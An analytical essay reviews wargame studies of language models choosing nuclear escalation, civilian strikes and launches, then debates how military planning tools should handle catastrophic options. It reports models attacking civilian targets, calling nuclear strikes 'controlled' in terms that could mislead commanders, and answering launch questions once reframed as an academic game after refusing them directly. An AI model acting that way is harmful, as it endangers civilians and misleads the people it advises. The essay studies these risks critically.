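The models chose from an escalation ladder, a list that runs from the mildest action to the most dangerous. The strategist Herman Kahn developed the idea in the 1960s. Payne's version has 30 actions:

- Eight are concessions, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender.
- One returns all forces to their positions before the crisis.
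- Eleven apply non-nuclear pressure, from a diplomatic protest to all-out conventional war.
- Ten are nuclear, from an announcement that nuclear weapons are "under consideration" to an attack on the enemy's capital and population centres.

The models read descriptions of the actions but didn't see their numerical values. At least one side used nuclear signals in every game. In 95% of games the crisis reached the level that Payne calls tactical nuclear use, and in 76% it reached strategic nuclear threats, such as targeting major cities and demanding surrender. Strategic nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two cases came from a rule that simulated accidents by occasionally replacing a nuclear-level action with one up to three steps higher. In those two cases, GPT-5.2 had chosen an expanded nuclear campaign and a final warning.

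The 95% figure probably overstates how often a model fired a weapon. It covers every action ranked at or above a limited nuclear strike, and two of the higher-ranked actions are threats. A game could therefore count as "tactical use" even if one side had only threatened the other's cities.

No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing badly. The mildest action any of them took was returning to the starting positions, which they chose 45 times (6.9% of all choices). Payne suggests that training may have made concessions harder for models to learn than escalation, or that the models treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. A simpler explanation is the scoring. Territory moved towards whichever side took the higher-ranked action, so a concession would normally lose ground, and a side that lost enough ground lost the game.

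Nuclear threats seldom worked, with the opponent moving to a lower level after only 25% of nuclear-level actions. The opponents were also models, and human leaders might respond differently. But the result is a reason to be wary of a tool that recommends a nuclear threat as a safe middle course between doing nothing and going to war.

GPT-5.2 reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. But the games with deadlines also had more alarming scenarios. In one, both players were told that whoever hesitated faced annihilation and that success required "decisive nuclear action". The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the deadline from the effect of the scenario.

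GPT-5.2 also described its nuclear plans in moderate language, calling a set of nuclear strikes "controlled" and "strictly limited to military targets". A commander reading that description alongside other options might think the plan was the restrained choice.

Conventional attacks can also kill civilians in large numbers. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) adapted the simulation by Rivera and colleagues to study which targets models choose. A single model played six invented nations for 14 turns, taking up to three actions per nation each turn. The 30 possible actions included five strikes on military targets, five on "dual-use" targets such as bridges and power stations, and five on civilian targets: a commercial airport, a refugee camp, a religious gathering, a hospital and a residential city.

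In 30 simulations per model, Llama 3.1 attacked at least one civilian target in two-thirds of runs, GPT-4o in about a third and Gemini 2.5 in a sixth. They averaged 3.47, 1.50 and 0.90 civilian strikes per simulation, respectively, although only the gap between Llama and Gemini was statistically clear. Each simulation allows up to 252 actions, so Llama's average is only about 1.4% of the maximum, but any deliberate attack on a refugee camp is unlawful.

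The strikes became more harmful as the simulations went on. Drinkall estimated civilian casualties for each dual-use and civilian target, based on three historical attacks. The average per strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. These estimates are rough and only useful for comparison. Drinkall also warns that the list of actions may have encouraged aggression, because half of them were strikes. A staff that followed military doctrine would have removed the civilian targets at the screening stage.

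### Launch rates, language and refusals

Touchent removed almost every practical reason not to launch a nuclear attack. Two invented countries, Alpha and Beta, compete for a resource called oranium by choosing a level of pressure from 0 to 10. Only Alpha has nuclear weapons. Level 10 destroys Beta, wins the game immediately and carries no risk of retaliation. In the prompt, Alpha's leadership expects the model to win, and there is no mention of civilians or ethics.

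Nine rounds have already happened, and the model decides only the last one. In one version Alpha is losing, with 10% of the oranium to Beta's 55%. In another the two are tied, and in a third Alpha leads 55% to 10% and will win without a launch. Touchent ran each version 30 times per model in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese. The table gives the share of English and Japanese runs in which the model launched.

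| Model | Losing, English | Losing, Japanese | Winning, English | Winning, Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% | 43% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% | 90% | 40% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 0% | 7% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 100% | 53% | 13% |
| Five other models | 93–100% | 93–100% | 79–100% | 85–100% |

The five other models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash, Mistral Large 3, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3.2) usually launched even when Alpha had already won, and prompting them in Japanese made little difference. For the Claude models and Gemini 3.1 Pro, Japanese prompts reduced launches in at least one version of the game. The largest drop came in the tied game, where Sonnet launched in 93% of English runs and 17% of Japanese ones.

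A follow-up experiment suggests that the language of the reasoning matters more than the language of the question. Touchent gave Sonnet the version in which Alpha is winning and told it which language to reason in. With an English prompt, it launched in 93% of runs when it reasoned in English and in 37% when it reasoned in Japanese. The instruction to write out its analysis in English raised the launch rate from 40% to 93%, so designers can't assume that more explicit reasoning makes a model more careful.

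Sonnet used moral language more often in Japanese, where one answer said there was no reason to accept the "moral cost" of a launch. In English, it launched in 1 of the 13 runs where it used moral language and in 11 of the other 17. The model wrote its reasons and its decision together, so this doesn't show that the moral language caused the restraint. The translation, done by Claude Opus 4.6, could also have changed the tone of the prompts.

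Translating a question into another language is not a reliable safeguard. Asking in French reduced Sonnet's launches to zero when Alpha was winning, but raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 53% to 100%. Two allied headquarters could get different advice from the same model if one asked a question in English and the other asked it in French.

Touchent chose a game partly because several models, especially Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike. All nine models answered when the same choice was presented as a move in an academic game. Touchent doesn't report how many direct questions the models refused, so the drop in refusals can't be measured.

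Jensen and colleagues addressed each model as an adviser on nuclear decisions and asked it to pick from a list, without using a game. They recorded only six refusals in about 380,000 answers, five of them from GLM. GLM recommended nuclear threats more often than any other model, but in one of its refusals it declined to say whether Russia should join a treaty banning nuclear tests. So if a chatbot refuses to say whether to start a nuclear war, a buyer learns little about what the same model would do in a planning tool, where the prompt defines its role and lists the options.

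### Why the results differ

The tests count different things, so their headline figures aren't directly comparable.

| Test | States | Decisions | Options | Task given to the model | What the main figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Real | One | Five | Recommend an action | Answers |
| Payne | Invented | Up to 40 turns | 30 | Prevail in a crisis scored by territory | Games |
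| Touchent | Invented | One, after nine scripted rounds | 11 levels | Win | Runs |
| Drinkall | Invented | 14 turns | 30, up to three a turn | Pursue a nation's objectives | Simulations |

A long game gives a model many chances to choose an extreme action. Payne's games averaged about 31 choices each. If every choice had an independent 10% chance of reaching the nuclear level in question, about 96% of games would reach it at least once. Models with similar tendencies could therefore produce both "95% of games" and "15% of answers". This calculation doesn't estimate Payne's underlying rate, because the choices in a real game influence one another.

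Long games may also make models more likely to propose catastrophic actions. An opponent's threat gives a model a reason to respond with a stronger one, and Drinkall found that harm increased in later turns. In Payne's games, a model that held back could lose territory, whereas in Jensen and colleagues' study the models' advice had no later consequences.

The instruction to win probably explains much of the gap between GPT-5.2's results. Touchent's rules reward winning and set no penalty for killing Beta's population, as GPT-5.2 wrote in one explanation. A model that treats the game as a puzzle therefore has little reason to avoid launching, at least when it is losing. When Alpha is already ahead, a launch does not advance the prompt's goal, so the high launch rates in that version are harder to excuse. But none of these four studies ran the same scenario with and without an instruction to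 win, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from that instruction.

Real military tasks come with objectives. An order to keep an island supplied is closer to "win" than to "recommend a course of action", and a weighted score that leaves out civilian deaths resembles Touchent's rules. The benchmark's low rate of nuclear use may therefore understate the risk from a tool that has to accomplish a mission.

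A model advising a real country can draw on that country's history and policies, such as China's pledge not to use nuclear weapons first, while a model advising a fictional "Alpha" has only the information in the prompt. The location of the crisis alone seems to matter less. Drinkall set the same crisis in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East and found no clear difference in civilian strikes.

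All of these studies gave the models a fixed list, whereas a planning tool such as COA-GPT generates its own plans. A list can include an extreme action that the model wouldn't have proposed, or omit a compromise that it would have chosen. The "None of the above" check suggests that free-text answers would contain more conditional and mixed proposals. They wouldn't necessarily be more stable, though. Jensen and colleagues cite earlier work by Shrivastava and colleagues on free-text answers in military crises, which found that rewording or rerunning a prompt changed the models' decisions.

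### Reducing escalation with prompts and temperature

Simple changes can reduce some of these tendencies. Elbaum and Panter repeated the neutral scenario from Rivera and colleagues with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, and ran each version ten times. They scored each nation's actions daily, giving −2 for a step such as opening peace talks and 60 for a nuclear attack. The average score without any changes was 6.37.

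They first lowered the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. Near zero, the model almost always picks the most likely word. Cutting the temperature from 1.0 to 0.5 reduced the average score to 3.96, and cutting it to 0.01 reduced the score to 3.33.

The researchers then returned to a temperature of 1.0 and changed what the model had to write before acting. Requiring it to reflect on balancing its objectives against the risk of provoking an adversary lowered the average score to 4.61, and requiring it to reflect on ways to de-escalate lowered the average to 2.76. Giving the model a 50-word summary of research on escalation, without requiring it to apply the research to its own decision, had much less effect, lowering the score by about 8%.

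The unchanged model rarely took nuclear actions, at about 0.08 per nation in each simulation, or roughly six across all ten runs. With the de-escalation prompt, it took none. This is encouraging, but six events are too few to show that the prompt removed the risk. The nations also continued to escalate over time. By the last day, the average escalation score reached 11.1 with the unchanged model and 6.5 with the prompt.

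Elbaum and Panter's results are too narrow to support their conclusion that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. They tested one small model in one scenario and acknowledge that they had no measure of whether the nations achieved their objectives. A model that always recommended peace talks would score very well but might be useless to a commander under attack. If a sentence about de-escalation can make a model more cautious, a sentence about victory could plausibly make it less cautious.

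Another limit of lowering the temperature is that it makes a model's most likely answer more frequent, whatever that answer is. Mistral-7B's usual behaviour was fairly mild, so less randomness led to fewer extreme actions. If a model already launches in nearly every run of Touchent's game, a lower temperature would probably remove the few runs in which it does not launch.

### Reading the games as predictions

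In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) object to treating games between models as forecasts of war. Panda and Reddie, who both study wargames, argue that the purpose of a wargame is to learn how people make decisions under pressure. Players bring professional habits, institutional knowledge and fear of the consequences, and researchers question them afterwards about their reasons. A game without people produces data about language models, and Panda and Reddie call it a "category error" to read that data as evidence of how human leaders would behave in a nuclear crisis.

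They also think we should expect these models to escalate. Classic works on nuclear strategy discuss threats and resolve at length, but much less has been written about accepting defeat or ending a nuclear war after limited use. Governments exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons in public because deterrence depends on being believed. They discuss their doubts in private, so a model trained on public text learns about the threats but not the doubts.

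This explanation is plausible but incomplete. The models in these tests probably learned from much of the same public writing, yet their nuclear-option rates ranged from 8% to 23% in the benchmark, and their launch rates from 0% to 100% in Touchent's game. Differences in how companies train and adjust their models must account for some of this variation. Payne suspects that training on human ratings explains GPT-5.2's restraint in games without deadlines, but can't confirm it without access to OpenAI's methods.

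The objection is strongest against claims that Payne's games show how likely a nuclear war is. It is weaker against claims about which options a decision-support tool might offer a commander, because those claims are about the model's output. Panda and Reddie accept that such games can reveal how models behave, but warn against reading too much into highly stylised settings. A move in a game is still only indirect evidence of how a model would advise a commander's staff. None of these four studies gave a model a real planning order, with its restraints, and then counted how many of its draft plans were catastrophic.

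The models tested are also older than today's strongest. Drinkall tested GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, Payne used GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Touchent ran every test on 1 March 2026. Newer models may be more or less restrained, and results for one model don't reliably predict those for even closely related models. In Touchent's tied game in English, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93% of runs, while Claude Opus 4.6, from the same company and generation, never launched.

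## Should catastrophic actions be left off the list?

In the last days of 2019, Pentagon officials gave Donald Trump a list of possible responses to attacks by Iranian-backed militias on Americans in Iraq. According to Business Insider, the options included strikes on Iranian ships, missile facilities and militia groups, as well as killing Qassem Soleimani, the general who commanded Iran's Quds Force. According to a New York Times report carried by Firstpost, killing Soleimani was the most extreme option, and the officials didn't think Trump would choose it. Trump rejected it on 28 December and approved air strikes on a militia instead. A few days later, angry at television pictures of the attack on the US embassy in Baghdad, he changed his mind, and an American strike killed Soleimani on 3 January 2020.

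Officials were still finishing their plans for dealing with Iran's response in the hours before the strike on Soleimani, according to The Times of Israel's *Given many options, aides were reportedly surprised Trump ordered Soleimani hit*. After the strike, Iran fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq housing American troops.

Bloomberg's *Pentagon Officials Stunned by Trump’s Order on Soleimani* points out that the claim that officials listed the killing only to make the other options look better comes from unnamed sources. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo also supported the option, so Trump might have heard about it even if the Pentagon had left it off the slide.

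Three former defence officials, Friend, Karlin and Schulman, argue in *Why did the Pentagon ever give Trump the option of killing Soleimani?* that bad military options should never reach a president's desk. They say an option should be a real proposal that is lawful, feasible and proportionate to the situation, serves the country's wider strategy and takes account of politics. They recall that Peter Rodman, a Pentagon official under George W. Bush, complained that the military struggled to offer anything between "do nothing and thermonuclear war". Officials who pad a menu with absurd choices assume the president knows those choices aren't serious, which is not always true.

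Friend and colleagues object mainly to options that nobody has examined properly. They note that two earlier administrations had considered targeting Soleimani and decided against it. Those decisions support careful vetting, but they also show that leaders can consider a dangerous option and reject it.

The opposing view is that elected leaders, not their staff or their software, should decide what is unthinkable. This dispute surfaced in 2018 over North Korea. *White House wants more options for North Korea military strike* (The New York Times, 2018) reported that White House officials believed the Pentagon was holding back military options, while Pentagon officials feared that giving Trump too many would make him more likely to act. *Mattis Laughs Off Report That Pentagon Is Pulling Punches On Military Options* (Schogol, 2018) reports that the defence secretary, James Mattis, told reporters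 the story bore no relation to events and that he had briefed Trump on military options several times. The newspaper stood by its account. CNAS (2018), a Washington think tank, offered the alternative explanation that the Pentagon had no good options, because no limited strike could do decisive damage without provoking devastating retaliation.

A president can't easily tell whether staff have failed to find a good option or are hiding one. Software makes this harder, because a contractor's engineer may have decided years before the crisis which options to leave out.

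### Which actions count

Before excluding catastrophic options, a designer has to define them in terms that software can apply. The simplest rule, a ban on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, is easy to check but lets through a conventional attack that starts a nuclear war. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, told a conference in August 2026 that he is more worried about a local conventional war that turns nuclear and spreads than about a large-scale nuclear strike on the United States, according to Gulf News' *Pentagon official warns of regional nuclear war*.

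Suppose a tool compares two conventional strikes. The figures are invented.

| | Option X | Option Y |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely deaths | 200 | 5,000 |
| Chance of killing 10 million | 1% | 0% |
| Mean deaths | about 100,000 | 5,000 |

The mean for X is 0.99 × 200 + 0.01 × 10,000,000, or 100,198. X looks 25 times safer than Y if the tool sorts by the most likely outcome, but about 20 times worse if it sorts by the mean.

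The two options have the same mean when X's chance of killing 10 million people is about 0.05%, or one in 2,000. Which option ranks higher by the mean therefore depends on whether the true chance is above or below that figure, and nobody can measure the true chance. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) points out that forecasters can learn from only a handful of crises in which nuclear use was even remotely plausible. It also cites evidence that leaders' estimates of the risk affect what they do. A commander who sees "1%" on a screen can't tell whether it came from good evidence or a guess.

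A usable definition of a catastrophic action needs a threshold for deaths and one for probability. A designer might, for example, define an option as catastrophic if it has at least a one-in-1,000 chance of killing 100,000 people. That rule would miss an option certain to kill 5,000, which many people would also call a catastrophe. Both thresholds are political choices, even if an engineer sets them.

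Uncertainty about probabilities also makes it hard to decide which options to exclude. If experts put the chance of escalation between 0.01% and 3%, a cautious designer would use 3%. Almost any attack on the forces of a nuclear-armed state would then count as catastrophic, and so might waiting, if delay could also lead to a wider war. Excluding everything that met the definition could leave a commander with an empty list.

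It is more practical to exclude only actions that would be catastrophic if they went as planned, such as a nuclear strike on a port or the destruction of a dam above a city. Conventional strikes that might escalate are too common to remove, so they have to stay on the list with the risk of escalation stated.

### The case for leaving them off

Putting an action on a list presents it as something a reasonable person might do. Trump returned to the Soleimani option within days of rejecting it. In the survey by Slovic and colleagues, some people who had first chosen the smaller nuclear strike moved to a far deadlier one once it was available. A computer's backing could add to the effect. RSIS's *Will AI Enhance Decision-Making in the Use of Nuclear Weapons?* (2025), a commentary from a Singapore research school, argues that people tasked with launching a nuclear weapon would feel less pressure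 if an AI had supported the decision, and so might launch more readily. It gives no evidence for this. Benk and Miller's word-puzzle experiment, where AI recommendations made people more inclined to say yes, is consistent with the argument, but the stakes were not comparable.

Software also creates problems that a human drafter might not. Jensen and colleagues found that a language model may include a nuclear option in one run and omit it in the next, so its presence on a given list may be due to chance. Under some scoring methods, an extreme option can also change the order of the others, even if nobody would choose it.

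Some actions are illegal. Friend and colleagues cite deliberate attacks on civilians or cultural sites, which the Pentagon ruled out after Trump suggested them in January 2020. A tool that scored such an attack would be calculating the benefits of a war crime. Many people would go further and argue that killing a city's population is wrong whatever it achieves, so giving it even a low score means treating it too much like an ordinary plan.

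However, the legal argument covers only some catastrophic actions. The US government holds that some nuclear strikes could be lawful. Someone who wants all nuclear strikes off the list needs a moral or practical reason as well.

### The case for listing them

The most common argument for including catastrophic actions is deterrence. An enemy that believes a president can only launch a massive nuclear attack or do nothing may bet that the president will do nothing. The Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative think tank, argues that more theatre nuclear forces, which are weapons for use in a regional war, would give a president more options and make American threats of limited use more credible. It argues that adversaries would then be more reluctant to start a war.

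American policy is moving in this direction. A Pentagon review will recommend more limited nuclear options, according to *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (Liang, 2026). Colby told the August conference that he wanted to offer "credible, rational nuclear options" for regional crises in which America's survival is not at stake (Arms Control Association, 2026). In a call covered by Breaking Defense (2026), Admiral Richard Correll, the head of Strategic Command, spoke of giving the president "decision space for any conceivable escalation scenario". One of the new weapons, a sea-launched nuclear cruise missile, should reach a limited operating capability in the early 2030s, according to congressional testimony by Kadlec (2026). Cirincione (2026), in *Donald Trump Will Soon Have New Ways to Start a Nuclear War*, argues that the plans will make nuclear war far more likely, the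 opposite of what Heritage predicts.

Even if Heritage is right, deterrence doesn't require a planning tool to suggest nuclear strikes unprompted, because an enemy can observe American weapons, exercises and speeches but not the options on the president's screen. Strategic Command could keep its prepared plans while the software that drafts options for a regional crisis left nuclear strikes out.

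The 1991 Gulf War gives this view some support. That January, Secretary of State James Baker warned Iraq's foreign minister that if Iraq used weapons of mass destruction, Americans would demand revenge and had the means to take it. In an oral history quoted by The Cipher Brief, Baker says the threat worked, but his evidence is thin because it rests on what Saddam Hussein implied to interrogators after his capture. Dick Cheney, then defence secretary, had asked for an analysis of nuclear strikes but could not recall discussing the subject with President George H. W. Bush. The warning apparently did not depend on anyone presenting Bush with a nuclear option.

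A better argument for inclusion is that leaving an option out hides a judgement from the person accountable for the result. In June 2025, Trump was deciding whether to bomb Fordow, an Iranian uranium enrichment plant deep inside a mountain. *Trump caution on US involvement linked to doubts about 'bunker buster' bomb* (2025), a Guardian report carried by The Irish Times, describes a briefing in which a Pentagon agency told defence officials that conventional bombs would collapse tunnels and bury the plant, but that perhaps only a tactical nuclear weapon could destroy it completely. According to two people familiar with the matter, the defence secretary and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs did not raise the nuclear option with Trump in their meetings, and he was not considering it.

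Officials had nonetheless told Trump that the conventional bombs would effectively eliminate Fordow. If the report is accurate, he may have missed both the agency's doubts about those bombs and the nuclear option. According to Common Dreams, a senior White House official told a Fox News correspondent that none of the report was true and that no options were off the table.

Leaders who suspect their staff are filtering the list can also look for options elsewhere. According to a book described by the Los Angeles Times (1991), Defense Secretary Dick Cheney went around Colin Powell, then Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, the day after Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990 because he was frustrated by Powell's reluctance to supply military options. A president could similarly get around a restricted planning tool by asking a commercial chatbot or an eager adviser, either of which may give a worse answer.

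### Do more nuclear options lead to more nuclear use?

Reddie and Goldblum (2023), in *Evidence of the unthinkable*, tested part of this dispute by examining whether people use nuclear weapons more often when they have smaller ones available. In their online war game, SIGNAL, three players compete over five rounds for territory, resources and infrastructure, and two of them have nuclear weapons.

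In 209 games, those two countries had only high-yield weapons, each of which destroys six hexagons. In another 216, they also had a low-yield weapon that destroys one hexagon and an electromagnetic-pulse weapon that disables the infrastructure on one. The estimated odds of nuclear use were 2% higher with the extra weapons, a difference far too small to distinguish from chance. These odds correspond to nuclear use in 72.7% of games without the extra weapons and 73.1% with them.

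That doesn't show that smaller weapons are harmless. With the 72.7% held fixed, the margin of error runs from about 64% to about 81% of games going nuclear when the extra weapons are available. When Reddie and Goldblum left out the final round, in which players could attack without fear of revenge, the estimates were 61% and 66%, a difference that could still be due to chance.

The players, who included members of a Berkeley research pool and online workers, also used nuclear weapons in nearly three-quarters of the games that offered only high-yield ones. Real leaders have been far more reluctant. If something about the game already made nuclear use feel less serious, adding smaller weapons could do little to strengthen that effect.

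The researchers then surveyed 208 people about similar situations. Respondents advised a fictional leader whose country faced an adversary's plan for a nearby military base, a cyberattack by an unknown attacker, and then a nuclear threat. They could recommend any number of actions and rank them. The shares below follow from the published regression results.

| Respondents who | High-yield weapons only | Smaller weapons added |
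|---|---|---|
| Recommended any nuclear use | 33% | 64% |
| Recommended high-yield use | 33% | 20% |
| Ranked nuclear use in their top three | 28% | 47% |
| Ranked nuclear use first | 9% | 15% |

Adding the smaller weapons nearly doubled the share who recommended some kind of nuclear use. It also drew some people away from the largest weapons, which supporters of limited options can cite. The difference in first choices was not statistically significant, so many respondents seem to have added a nuclear strike to their recommendations without ranking it first. Some of the increase may be mechanical, since respondents could select as many options as they liked and had more nuclear ones to choose from.

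The survey's results may differ from the game's because the survey had no opponent who could hit back. Researchers at Sandia National Laboratories, where the game was partly developed, suggest that the game's weak result may have arisen because both sides had the same arsenal, or because having nuclear weapons at all matters more than their type (Reinhardt, Lakkaraju and Armenta, 2023, *Experimental Wargaming at Sandia National Laboratories*). Their slides also show that once fighting began, games with the smaller weapons generally escalated faster, but the researchers label that analysis preliminary and inconclusive.

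This is modest evidence for the critics' side on the Pentagon's plans, but it is less informative about AI tools. Reddie and Goldblum changed which weapons participants had, and everyone in these comparisons had at least the high-yield ones. No participant chose from a list that omitted nuclear strikes while the weapons remained in the arsenal, as users of a restricted planning tool would.

### Should AI score nuclear strikes?

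Some analysts want AI to do more than list nuclear options. *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* (Peters, 2026), a commentary by a Heritage Foundation director, proposes a model of Chinese decision-making that would estimate how China might respond to each American strike. The model would draw on profiles of Chinese leaders, China's assumed objectives and the forces on both sides.

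In his invented example, the United States destroys a naval base on Hainan island with conventional weapons. The model gives a 68% chance that China attacks American bases in Guam and Japan with conventional weapons, a 20% chance that it does nothing, a 10% chance that it destroys the base on Guam with a nuclear weapon, and a 2% chance that it strikes Hawaii with one. A ban on nuclear weapons would leave this strike on the list, even though the model gives a 12% chance of a nuclear reply. A commander would need to see that estimate if it were sound.

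Peters also imagines a president who has ordered a nuclear strike on Chinese forces after China used nuclear weapons first. The commander asks the model which version of the strike would most likely end the war and which would most likely bring a full-scale nuclear response. Because the president has already decided to use nuclear weapons, a tool that refused to help might leave the commander with a more dangerous strike. Peters would treat the model's answer as one input among several and leave the choice to humans.

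His argument is conditional: if AI can predict an enemy's response better than humans can, he writes, then it is irresponsible not to use it. Nobody knows whether it can. Checking a forecast of 2% would take many similar crises, and there has never been a crisis like this one. Panda and Reddie's warning applies here too, because a model that plays a Chinese leader produces data about the model rather than the leader.

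An RSIS commentary reaches the opposite conclusion and advises governments not to use language models for real decisions of this kind until researchers understand the models' tendency to escalate. It argues that the models have no history of nuclear wars to learn from and can't detect deliberate deception. It also cites Vasily Arkhipov, a Soviet naval officer who persuaded his captain not to fire a nuclear torpedo during the 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis. These are good reasons to doubt a model's forecasts, but human forecasters lack that history too.

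If governments use the models anyway, RSIS wants developers to build in a bias towards de-escalation. This has some merit, since nobody can undo a nuclear strike. But commanders who didn't know about the bias would get slanted advice, and those who did might discount every warning the tool gave.

Leo Keay suggests a more limited use in RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*. Keay gives a language model military doctrine, historical cases and findings from war games, has it weigh escalation against restraint, and runs each scenario hundreds of times. The aim is to find ways a war could turn nuclear, not to predict which one will occur. In these runs, nuclear use tended to begin when a side was about to lose a regional war, well before its survival was in question. Keay's exercises with human players had similar results, but the model had been given findings from such exercises, which partly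 explains the agreement.

This approach suits conventional strikes better than a percentage such as 12% does, because it gives planners much more to work with. Beside the attack on Hainan, a tool could display a warning that China might mistake the strike for the start of an attack on its nuclear forces. Planners can discuss that risk, look for evidence and perhaps change the plan to make the mistake less likely.

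### Analysing the option only on request

*My American Journey*, Powell's memoir, extracted in Time, recounts that Cheney asked him during the build-up to the Gulf War to look into nuclear strikes on Iraqi army units. "We're not going to let that genie loose," Powell replied. Cheney agreed but still wanted to know what such a strike would take. The staff found that seriously damaging a single armoured division spread out across the desert would need a considerable number of small nuclear weapons. Powell wrote that the results "unnerved" him. He showed them to Cheney and then had them destroyed.

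In an oral history quoted by The Cipher Brief, Cheney said that he had to ask several times, and was then told that it would take 17 weapons for one division of the Republican Guard. Both men came away with a low opinion of the option.

A planning tool could follow a similar rule, presenting a catastrophic option only if the decision-maker asks for an analysis of it. This answers the main objection to exclusion, because the decision-maker can still consider any option. It also prevents a catastrophic option from appearing by chance, and from distorting the scores of the other options if the software removes it before calculating them.

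A tool that leaves catastrophic actions off its list would have to disclose the omission. Suppose a president had asked how to destroy Iran's enrichment plant at Fordow. A tool that left out nuclear strikes without disclosing it might rank conventional bombs first and imply that they would destroy the plant. A better answer would be that no option within the tool's limits was likely to destroy the plant completely, and that bombing might delay Iran's nuclear programme by up to a few years. The president could then accept a delay, negotiate, or ask which options had been excluded.

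A leader under pressure may not think to ask about an option that a tool leaves out. Weiner's survey experiment suggests this is a real danger with the option not to launch. It is much less of a danger with nuclear strikes, since every American president knows the weapons exist. A tool can therefore leave out nuclear strikes and rely on the president to ask about them, but it should always list the option not to launch.

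It also matters who can request the analysis. If any staff officer could, an aide who favoured a nuclear strike could paste the result into an option paper, which would put the strike back on the list with a computer's apparent support. Limiting requests to the accountable leader or a few named deputies would prevent this, but would take somewhat longer.

The analysis also can't be relied on to discourage officials from a strike. The 1990 study put Cheney off because the number of weapons was so high. If the staff had told him that two would be enough, his curiosity might have led to a plan. The request itself could also influence the model, as added sentences about survival and a nuclear strike did with some models in the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues. A safer rule would have the tool set out the likely deaths, possible responses and non-nuclear alternatives without recommending or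 ranking the strike. Nobody appears to have tested such a rule on a working planning tool.

The rule also wouldn't keep option X off the list. That strike uses conventional weapons and will most likely kill 200 people, but it has a 1% chance of killing 10 million. The tool would list it without anyone asking for it.

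## If they stay on the list, how should they be shown?

Even if designers leave nuclear options off the list, it will still include conventional strikes that might start a nuclear war, and a leader may ask to see the nuclear options anyway. Ideas for presenting such options come mostly from psychologists, with some from nuclear-policy scholars and computer scientists who study AI advice. Some of these ideas conflict, and most of the experiments behind them tested members of the public.

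### Numbness to large death tolls

Slovic (2023) defines psychic numbing as indifference to the suffering and death of large numbers of people. In *If I look at the mass I will never act* (2007), he observed that people who would make a great effort to rescue one victim often become indifferent when the victim is "one of many". *Valuing life* explains this with the value function from prospect theory, a model of how people weigh gains and losses. The curve rises steeply at first and then flattens, so each further death adds less to the perceived loss than the one before.

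Suppose, for illustration, that how bad a death toll feels grows with the square root of the number of deaths. Two million deaths would then feel about 4.5 times as bad as 100,000, although 20 times as many people would die.

In a survey by Slovic and colleagues about a fictional war with Iran, a strike that killed 2 million civilians had nearly as much support as one that killed 100,000 when continuing the ground war would mean 100 or 1,000 American deaths. A clear gap appeared only as American deaths rose beyond 8,000. At 40,000, 50% supported the smaller strike and 36% supported the larger.

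The researchers also tested the curve directly. In one version, a nuclear strike cut American deaths from 8,000 to zero, and in another it cut them from 20,000 to 12,000. Both strikes saved 8,000 soldiers, but on the square-root scale the first saving is worth 89 and the second only 32. Support was lower for the second strike, as expected. Numbness may not fully explain the difference, since a strike that leaves 12,000 Americans to die could also look like a failure.

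Some respondents wanted to punish Iran and were not numb to the deaths. The survey asked about eight attitudes, such as support for the death penalty. People who held at least five of them were almost five times as likely to choose a nuclear strike as people who held one or none. A better picture of the deaths might not dissuade these respondents.

Post, Slovic and McDermott (2026), in *The Risk of Relying on Cooler Heads to Prevail in Nuclear War*, want advisers to make consequences as vivid as possible and to include long-term political, economic, environmental and humanitarian harm. Post used to advise US Strategic Command on nuclear strikes. In a decision-support tool, the entry for a strike might give the expected death toll and then describe the burns, the hospitals that would stop working and the state of the city a year later.

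There is some evidence that this works. In *Awareness of the Specific Harm Caused by Nuclear Weapons Reduces Americans’ Support*, the anti-war group World BEYOND War summarises two survey experiments by Lisa Koch and Matthew Wells. Vivid information about what nuclear weapons do to a city made respondents less likely to support using them, and so did an explicit risk of retaliation.

Vividness can also increase support for force, depending on whose deaths the display makes vivid. Trump changed his mind about killing Soleimani after television showed pictures of the attack on the US embassy in Baghdad. In the Iran survey, merely giving a figure of 100 American deaths raised support for nuclear use. A tool that showed photographs of the soldiers at risk but only a number for the foreign civilians would worsen numbness to the civilians' deaths, so tools would need to describe both groups in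 the same way.

The layout of the numbers may also matter. Several respondents divided one death toll by the other, and one found a ratio of five Iranian civilians to each American "more acceptable to stomach" than the alternative. Putting the two tolls next to each other encourages that calculation, but separating them would make it harder to see how many people would die under each option. I know of no layout that avoids both problems.

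### Ranges, percentages and assumptions

A single figure for deaths doesn't show how much the outcome could vary. Ranking options by their most likely toll can also give the opposite order from ranking them by their mean toll, as with the two strikes compared earlier. A tool could instead show a range for the most likely outcome, then the toll if things go badly and what would have to happen for that to occur.

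Weiner and Kütt's virtual-reality simulation gave casualties as ranges, but the published accounts don't compare ranges with single figures. A reader may choose whichever end of a range suits the plan they already prefer. Nearly every option in a crisis between nuclear powers, including waiting, has a terrible worst case, so showing worst cases doesn't help anyone choose unless each has a rough likelihood beside it.

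The likelihood is the hardest number to supply, and displaying "2%" would suggest that somebody had measured it. Showing the specialists' lowest and highest estimates, with a note that no comparable case exists, would be more honest. The tool could also label each number as a measurement, a simulation result or a judgement, to help a leader tell an aircraft's range from a guess about an enemy's intentions.

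The leader also needs to know which guesses could change the ranking. The British Treasury's *Green Book* asks officials for "switching values", the values at which a different option would become the recommended one. A planning tool could print a line such as "The convoy would rank first if its chance of success were above 67%. The current estimate is 56%." The leader could then ask whoever supplied the 56% how sure they were.

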